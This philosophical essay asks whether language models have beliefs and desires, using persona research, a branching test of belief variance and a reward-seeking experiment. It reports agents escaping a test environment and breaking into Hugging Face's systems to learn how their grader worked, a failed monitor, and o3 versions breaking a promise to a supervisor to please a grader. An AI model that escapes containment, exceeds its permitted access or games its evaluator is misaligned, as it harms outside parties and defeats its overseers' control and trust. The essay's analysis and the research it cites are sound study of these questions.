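Congdon raises a harder case for both threads and virtual instances, in which two models take turns writing single tokens. He expects that the result would still be coherent. If he is right, an interpretationist has reason to treat the whole conversation as one believer, because doing so lets her predict what comes next. A representationalist looking for a single lasting state that guides the answers would have trouble finding one, because the two networks encode information differently. So we may have to decide what belief is before we can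 identify the believer.

### Characters within a conversation

The same model can take on different characters. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers have since found directions in networks' activations that correspond to character traits. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that models tend to settle into a few stable personas, such as the helpful assistant, an "evil" character, and one that claims to be conscious. They consider whether each persona within a conversation is a separate mind, or whether a persona is a single mind that can appear in many conversations at once.

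Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on a conversation in which a model had come to call itself a "ghost in the machine". Without changing the text, they edited the results the model had stored while writing its earlier replies, shifting them towards the assistant persona. When they then asked it ten times who it was, it called itself a "language model" every time. This suggests that a persona lasts through a conversation at least partly because the model draws on traces of it stored during earlier replies.

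If personas were the believers, however, a new believer could begin with its predecessor's memories. Suppose a user tells the assistant that her train leaves at three, and the conversation later drifts until the chatbot claims to be conscious. It can still remind her about the train. Beckmann and Butlin compare this with Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed drastically after an iron rod went through his head. We usually say that Gage changed, not that somebody else took his place. It also seems simpler to say that one believer kept its belief about the train while its character changed.

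But a change of persona may also affect what a model treats as true. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that the truth direction in a network can depend on the persona, while merely playing a historical figure such as Darwin leaves the model's representations of truth largely intact. A persona that appears in many conversations could hold contradictory beliefs if different users told it different things. Beckmann and Butlin don't think this rules the view out, since one person can hold different beliefs at different times. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes further and treats the character as the real minded entity, on the ground that we need its mental states to predict the conversation efficiently.

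### The branching test

Smolin and Wilder found a way to measure how much a model's beliefs vary between conversations. For each of 30 cases per subject, they had a model write five separate pieces of reasoning about the case, without asking it for a number. After each piece, they asked for a probability five times, so each case had five branches with five answers on each. They then calculated

share = V_between / (V_between + V_within),

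where V_between is the variance between branches and V_within is the variance among answers on the same branch. If the typical spread was seven percentage points between branches and also seven within them, the share would be 49 / (49 + 49), or one half. The actual figures were typically around that. So for a given patient, about half the variance in the model's answers came from which piece of reasoning it had written first.

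In a second version, Smolin and Wilder put all sixteen questions to the model after each piece of reasoning. They could usually predict an answer better from other answers on the same branch than from those on a different branch, though both helped. This suggests that conversations with the same model start from similar opinions and can then diverge. They ran these tests only on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, so the results may differ in the strongest models.

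The branching test doesn't show whether the believer is a thread or a virtual instance. The reasoning may contain a phrase such as "several warning signs", which would lead any reader to give a higher number. Researchers could give the same reasoning to a different model and see whether its answers followed the branch as closely as the original model's did. If they did, we could predict the answers from the conversation alone, whichever model was running, as Chalmers would expect. If they didn't, we would have more reason to agree with Beckmann and Butlin.

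The main experiment raises a similar problem, because Smolin and Wilder asked the sixteen questions in separate prompts. On Chalmers's view, sixteen different threads answered them. Suppose sixteen doctors with the same training each answered one question about every patient. We could probably predict many of their answers from a single number per patient, because they would worry about the same patients, even though no single doctor gave all the answers. The high concordance doesn't by itself show that the answers came from one believer. The branching test is better evidence that a conversation can have an opinion of its own, because it compares answers about the same patient.

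*The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, and we may not need to choose only one when we ascribe beliefs. It makes sense to ascribe a belief to the model when the belief comes from training and appears in nearly every conversation, as the one about Paris does. If a chatbot believes that a user's train leaves at three because she just said so, it makes more sense to ascribe that belief to the conversation, since we shouldn't expect the same model to know about the train when it talks to someone else.

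### What prediction gives each side

The results for the strongest models are close to what an interpretationist's theory requires. A single number predicted thirteen decisions about a patient, and the same formula worked for werewolves and survey experiments. Nobody could derive those predictions by hand from the network's weights. The test could also have failed, and for the weaker models it partly did. An interpretationist therefore has a reason to ascribe definite degrees of belief to GPT-5.6 that she doesn't have for Gemma 3 4B, but this evidence covers only the kind of decisions that Smolin and Wilder tested.

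A representationalist can accept all these results. The number z is part of the observer's statistical model, and Smolin and Wilder calculated it without looking inside any network. If programmers had filled Block's look-up machine with a consistent doctor's replies, its answers could fit the formula just as well, but a representationalist would still deny that the machine believed anything about the patients. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that they are evidence of belief.

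She could also look for a pattern of activations that rises and falls with z from one patient to the next, then change it and see whether all thirteen decisions shifted as the formula predicts. If they did, she would have good evidence for an inner state that comes in degrees and guides what the model does.

Both sides can learn less from the experiment about what models want. In twelve of the thirteen decisions, the question supplied the threshold, the payoffs or the costs, so Smolin and Wilder could predict the answers by assuming only that the model would follow its instructions, not that it had aims of its own.

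## The Hugging Face attack, explained by what the agents wanted

In their experiment, Smolin and Wilder gave the models their goals in the questions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security problems pursued something nobody had asked for. They escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, about 700 agents took part, and OpenAI didn't know for a week that its own agents were responsible.

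A short explanation is that the agents wanted a high score on the test and believed that Hugging Face had the code that would grade them. If m is one of these agents, a realist will read the explanation as

∃s ∃d (s is m's belief that the code is at Hugging Face, d is m's desire for a high score, and s and d together caused m to join the attack).

This requires two inner states, a belief and a desire, whereas the sentence about Paris required at most one. A pragmatist will say the explanation commits us to much less, perhaps only to the claim that the agent acted as something with that belief and desire would act.

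### A motive that turned out to be wrong

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's grader worked. The agents could already produce the answers, but they believed the grader would also check whether they had got them honestly. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not included any such check. Many people had at first thought the agents wanted the answers. In an early statement, OpenAI wrote that the models "inferred" that Hugging Face might have solutions and, "knowing this", looked for secret information that would help them cheat.

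So people replaced one claim about what the agents wanted with another, without having to look inside a network. The investigators relied on the agents' messages and written reasoning, and on what the agents had already achieved. The corrected explanation also needs the agents' false belief. If we mention only how the grader really worked, the attack looks pointless, just as the nursing robot's trip to the empty drawer does if we mention only where the pills are now.

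Raphaël Millière, the philosopher who wrote *The Philosophy of Language Models* with Buckner, defends this kind of explanation on the grounds that it compresses the behaviour and yields counterfactuals we can test without knowing what goes on inside the agents. The first point recalls Dennett's real patterns. The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and we can say in a sentence what most of the activity was for. The explanation also predicts that the agents would have handed in the answer and stopped if they had believed that only the answer counted, and that they would have shown more interest in another company if they had believed it had the grader's code. And if they wanted a high score, they should have looked for ways to cheat mainly when they couldn't get one honestly. Forlini reports some evidence for this last prediction. The hardest 22% of the tasks made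 up 93% of those that the agents discussed with each other.

Millière also warns against dramatic metaphors. Newspapers called the agents "rogue", which suggests that they had turned against their makers or longed to be free. Neither follows from wanting a high score. Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means* describes the opposite mistake, which is to reason that an AI wouldn't go to such lengths for a silly test because no human would. This assumes that anything with wants must have human ones.

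Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, objects more generally to talk of intentions, complaining that the AI industry reads them into whatever models do. One of his examples is Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, who thinks the agents attacked as "part of a general strategy" to "understand" how they would be graded. But Wijk and colleagues found something close to this when they read the agents' reasoning, so Coxon seems a poor example of reading in too much. Salvaggio has a better case against people who infer much larger motives from this one without further evidence.

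Explaining the attack by what the agents wanted could also distract from what people did. OpenAI found that the agents behaved worst when they had a great deal of time to work on a task that might be impossible, and its monitoring failed to alert the researchers. These facts help explain the attack too, but the agents' motive can still be part of the explanation, just as we can explain a theft by both the thief's wish for money and the owner's failure to lock the door.

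### What wanting adds to believing

Cheung quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who sets feelings aside and defines wanting as "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims". We already use the word this way when we say a cat scratches at the door because it wants to come in. English also has a weaker sense, as in "the soup wants salt", where the soup does nothing to get the salt.

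Cheung concludes from Gowers's definition that models want the reward they were trained on, because training makes them good at earning it. This conclusion is hasty, for much the same reason as the redescription fallacy. The reward that shaped a system need not be what the system now aims at. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned only to run to the right. A model may likewise earn high scores without representing scores.

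Beliefs and desires differ in what an agent should do when they don't match the world. If an agent believes that the code is at Hugging Face and finds that it isn't, it should drop that belief. If it wants a high score and doesn't have one, it hasn't made a mistake, and it should keep trying. So before we say that an agent wants something, we look for whether it tries another method when one fails and stops when it achieves the aim.

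We also can't work out what a system wants from its behaviour unless we know something about its beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* quotes Robert Stalnaker, who defines a desire for something as a readiness to do what would probably lead to it, provided that the agent's beliefs are correct. On this definition, the attack fits other combinations of belief and desire. For example, the agents may have wanted to please OpenAI's researchers and wrongly believed that the researchers wanted a high score by any means, which would have led them to do much the same things.

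Some philosophers say that a desire must do more than dispose someone to act. It must also direct their attention to what would satisfy it, or dispose them to feel pleasure when it seems to be satisfied. Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to get something from being genuinely attracted to it. A man who feels compelled to turn on every radio he sees, but finds nothing appealing about doing so, has only the disposition. An agent trained to be very persistent might be more like him than like someone who loves music. *AI Wellbeing* suggests that genuine attraction may require only that a disposition come from reasoning towards one's basic goals, rather than from habit or some disturbance. The Hugging Face agents reasoned about how to get a passing score, so they might meet that condition, but they would not count as genuinely attracted to a passing score if attraction has to involve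 feeling.

Wants also have to be weighed against each other. Shea's *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* gives the example of a guest who wants food but doesn't gorge himself at the buffet, because he also wants his friends' respect. If he weighed these goals differently from one minute to the next, he would keep undoing what he had just achieved. Shea points out that accounts based on patterns of behaviour already require some coherence, since without it there would be no pattern. A realist could find states that represent goals even in a system whose goals constantly defeat each other, so she has to add coherence as a further condition for being an agent.

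Agents joined the attack although they recognised that it went beyond their assigned tasks, so any aim they had of staying within those tasks had little effect on what they did. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments for the group, which is odd if each wanted only a high score for itself. In some cases they thought the grader would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. But that doesn't explain why they helped, and we may have to say that they also wanted the others to pass.

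### Goals that anyone can read

In some systems, we can see where the goals are. *AI Wellbeing*, by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, discusses Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language agents. Each agent has a file of English sentences that record what it has observed, along with a description of its job, relationships and goals. A program picks out the important sentences and passes them to a language model, which writes a plan for the day. One agent's description included the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their suggestions into its plans.

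Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that these sentences are beliefs and desires even under Fodor's representationalism. They have content, they affect what the agent does, and we can predict the agent by reasoning about what it believes and wants. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini joke that language agents satisfy the language of thought hypothesis because "their language of thought is English". In the realist's formula, s and d would then be lines of text. We could easily test whether a particular line was the agent's desire for a party by deleting it and seeing whether the agent still sent out invitations.

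But a sentence about a goal isn't always a desire. A note on the fridge that says "buy milk" has content and affects what people do, but it doesn't want milk. It works because somebody who reads it wants to do the shopping. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that a Smallville agent is the whole system, file and model together, and that the file plays a fixed role in all its planning. That answers the objection about the note, but we may still wonder whether the system plans a party because it wants one or because the model inside it wants to follow the text, if it wants anything. We could find out more by adding a goal to the file that conflicts with what the model usually does and seeing whether the agent pursues it.

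Nobody has found a file that told the Hugging Face agents to fool their grader. OpenAI hasn't published the exact prompt it gave them, but it maintains that their behaviour was unintended. The agents did write out their reasoning during the task, and the reason they gave most often for joining the attack was curiosity about how the grader worked. This is useful evidence, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning often doesn't connect clearly with what it finally does, so we can't simply treat a sentence in it as the desire that caused the attack.

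Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the view that models have desires by extending their argument about answering questions. They argue that if ordinary descriptions of what models do are literally true, models have a whole set of connected mental states, including desires. They do not look for these desires in a file or a network. Some people object that models lack motivation of their own. Cappelen and Dever reply that either models do have it or desire doesn't require it.

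To apply their method to the attack, we can start with the fact that the agents tried to find out how the grader worked. Trying to find something out implies wanting to know it. The inference is sound, but a sceptic will say that the word "tried" already assumes what Cappelen and Dever want to prove. The case for taking "tried" literally is that the agents adjusted their actions to what they had learned, which is a large part of what we mean by trying.

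### Whose purposes were they?

On 24 November 2026, Nicholas Shea summarised his new paper, *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026). He argues that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, act for purposes, but that these purposes now come from outside them, whereas living things have their own. He doesn't think something must be made of living matter to have its own purposes. He thinks AI systems could develop in that direction, and he sees "tiny hints" of it already, but he would prefer us to keep them as tools.

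Shea says that this holds even when AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend, so the attack is not a counterexample to his view. But his view doesn't give us a reason to stop explaining the attack by what the agents wanted. A soldier may guard a bridge for a purpose his general chose, and we still need to know what he is trying to do if we want to predict where he will stand. Shea's denial would matter more if we wanted to blame the agents or ask whether failure was bad for them.

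Tom Cochrane draws a stronger conclusion in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026). He regards a mental state as a task that someone performs to achieve a goal. If AI agents have no goals of their own, they have no mental states, and so presumably no beliefs. He compares them to a thermostat, which regulates the temperature without having that goal. He accepts that AI agents develop complex and surprising sub-goals, but thinks these mean nothing apart from the aims people set. Likewise, running past a defender in football makes sense only as a step towards scoring, and scoring only as part of the game.

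The comparison with football fits the attack badly. OpenAI's researchers set the tests to find out how good the models were at computer security. A score obtained by fooling the grader would have defeated that aim, yet the agents organised their work around fooling the grader for days. So we can't make sense of their sub-goals just by asking what the researchers wanted. Cochrane could say that the agents had a distorted version of a human aim, since people had made the score matter. That may be true, but a person can also get an aim from her parents, distort it, and pursue it as her own.

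Cochrane has another reason for denying that the agents have their own goals. He thinks that genuine agents pursue goals to promote what they care about, and that living things can generate goals because their minds grew out of the processes that keep their bodies alive. A person buys a sandwich because she is hungry, and nothing similar explains why an agent should care about its score. This is a good reason to doubt that a low score would be bad for the agent, but a weaker reason to deny that the agent wanted a high one, unless we already accept that all wanting involves caring.

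### Saying and doing

A language model on its own produces only text, so it can be hard to distinguish what it does from what it merely says. Suppose a model writes a command that deletes a file. If a program runs the command, the model has deleted the file. The network may do exactly the same thing when the command only appears in a chat window, where it shows the user how to delete a file.

*AI Wellbeing* counts verbal behaviour as action, which makes it easier for a chatbot to qualify as having desires. But if a chatbot that can only talk writes that it would love to see Paris, we can't tell whether it wants to see Paris or, as Frankish might suggest, only wants to give a suitable reply, because both desires would produce the same sentence.

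People can act by speaking. A patient who can't leave his bed may ask a nurse to open the window, ask again if she forgets, and then try the next nurse. We know he wants the window open because he varies what he says until he gets it. A text-only model could pursue an aim in the same way, for instance by returning to a subject that the user kept avoiding. If it said it wanted something but passed up every opportunity to get it, we should stop taking its words as evidence of a desire.

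With agents the distinction is clearer, because their commands have results they can observe. The Hugging Face agents wrote about learning how the grader worked, and they also tried to learn it, switching to other approaches when one failed. Their messages to each other were both speech and a means to an end, since they used them to assign tasks that other agents took up.

### Changing a belief to find a desire

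Several combinations of belief and desire can often explain the same behaviour. A model that writes good code may want to satisfy its users, or it may want to satisfy a grader that rewards whatever users like. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research published an experiment that separated these two desires. They changed what models believed about what users and graders prefer, then measured how the models' behaviour changed.

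They started with harmless matters of style, such as whether to put text in a program between single or double quotation marks. They trained one copy of a model on invented memos, articles and other documents saying that OpenAI's automatic grader prefers single quotation marks and that users prefer double ones. They trained a second copy of the same model on documents with the two preferences reversed. About 4,600 documents covered each party's preference. The documents described only what the graders and users liked and never showed a model acting on it, so neither copy could just imitate the behaviour. Both copies then wrote programs.

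Let R₁ be the share of programs with mainly single quotation marks from the copy that believes the grader prefers them, and R₂ the share from the other copy. The measure is

gap = logit R₁ − logit R₂,

where logit x is again ln(x / (1 − x)). A simplified model shows why this works. Suppose b is the model's habitual leaning towards single quotation marks, g is how much it cares about the grader's preference, and u is how much it cares about the users'. Then

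logit R₁ = b + g − u and logit R₂ = b − g + u,

so the gap is 2(g − u). The habit cancels out, and a positive gap means that the model cares more about the grader.

Højmark and colleagues had good reason to change two beliefs at once, because they had learned little from an early version that changed only one. For example, they had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After it learned from the researchers' documents that European law favoured a certain style, it concluded that the leadership must want it to obey the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that wanted to please users might follow the grader's preference because it assumed that users shared it. That explanation fails if the model believes that users want the opposite.

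The researchers didn't tell the models about the preferences in a prompt, because the models might not have believed such odd claims, or might have recognised a test and done what they thought the testers wanted. To check the method, the researchers applied it to three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

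They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The later versions sided more strongly with the grader against each of the other parties, on average over fourteen coding tests. How strongly the models sided with one party over another changed much less when neither was the grader.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

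| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high under the first belief as under the second for the late version, and about twice as high for the early version. Both sets of documents also made the early version break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because they kept mentioning honesty. This affects the individual percentages more than the difference between the copies.

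Models trained to cheat on coding tests also cared more about the grader. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one such model, gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in another, Kimi K2.5.

We can't conclude from these results what the Hugging Face agents wanted. The results come from short tasks, and the rising trend comes from a single training run of an older model. The method compares only the parties that the researchers chose, so a model might care most about something they left out. It also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means, such as to avoid retraining. But researchers could test the explanation of the attack in a similar way. In a sealed simulation, they could give some agents the belief that the grader looks only at the answer, and see whether those agents lost interest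 in how the grader worked.

### What a changeable belief adds to the realist's case

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour is "causally sensitive to its beliefs about grader preferences". This is hard to read in the light, everyday sense that Kalis finds in "because", since the definition treats beliefs as causes. It would therefore commit us to beliefs even on the view, suggested by Azzouni, that only talk of causally effective things carries such a commitment.

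The experiment also gives realists a kind of evidence that prediction alone does not. Smolin and Wilder only inferred a degree of belief from some answers and used it to predict others, whereas Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed and found that the models acted differently. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that physicists have the best reason to think electrons are real when they can use electrons to investigate something else, and Højmark and colleagues used beliefs in this way to investigate desires.

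The same documents also affected models differently depending on whom the models had learned to please, so they instilled more than a disposition to write code in a certain style. A model that believes the grader likes single quotation marks and users like double ones will use single ones to please the grader and double ones to please users. Beliefs are supposed to work like this, combining with different desires to produce different actions.

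A dispositionalist can accept all of this. Stalnaker defines belief by what someone would do given her desires, so he would expect models with the same belief but different desires to behave differently. A dispositionalist could add that the researchers trained the whole network on thousands of documents, which altered many weights and perhaps other dispositions besides the intended belief. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the copies with the original model on a wide range of unrelated tasks. They also found that a model could state an instilled claim when asked about it but fail to use it in a task. A realist might say that the model stored the belief but didn't retrieve it, while Schwitzgebel might call this an in-between case of believing.

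To get closer to the s in the formula, researchers would have to find what the training changed. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader in its model Claude Fable 5. Steering the model's activations against this representation changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. But a representation of the grader is not a belief about what the grader prefers. Researchers could look for a state that appears when a model learns from the documents that the grader prefers single quotation marks, and then reverse that state alone. If the model then denied the claim and stopped acting on it, whatever its goal, a realist could identify that state as the belief. If researchers could undo the effect only by retraining the whole network, the model would still have believed the claim in the thin sense, but there would be less reason to think that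 the belief was a discrete state inside it.
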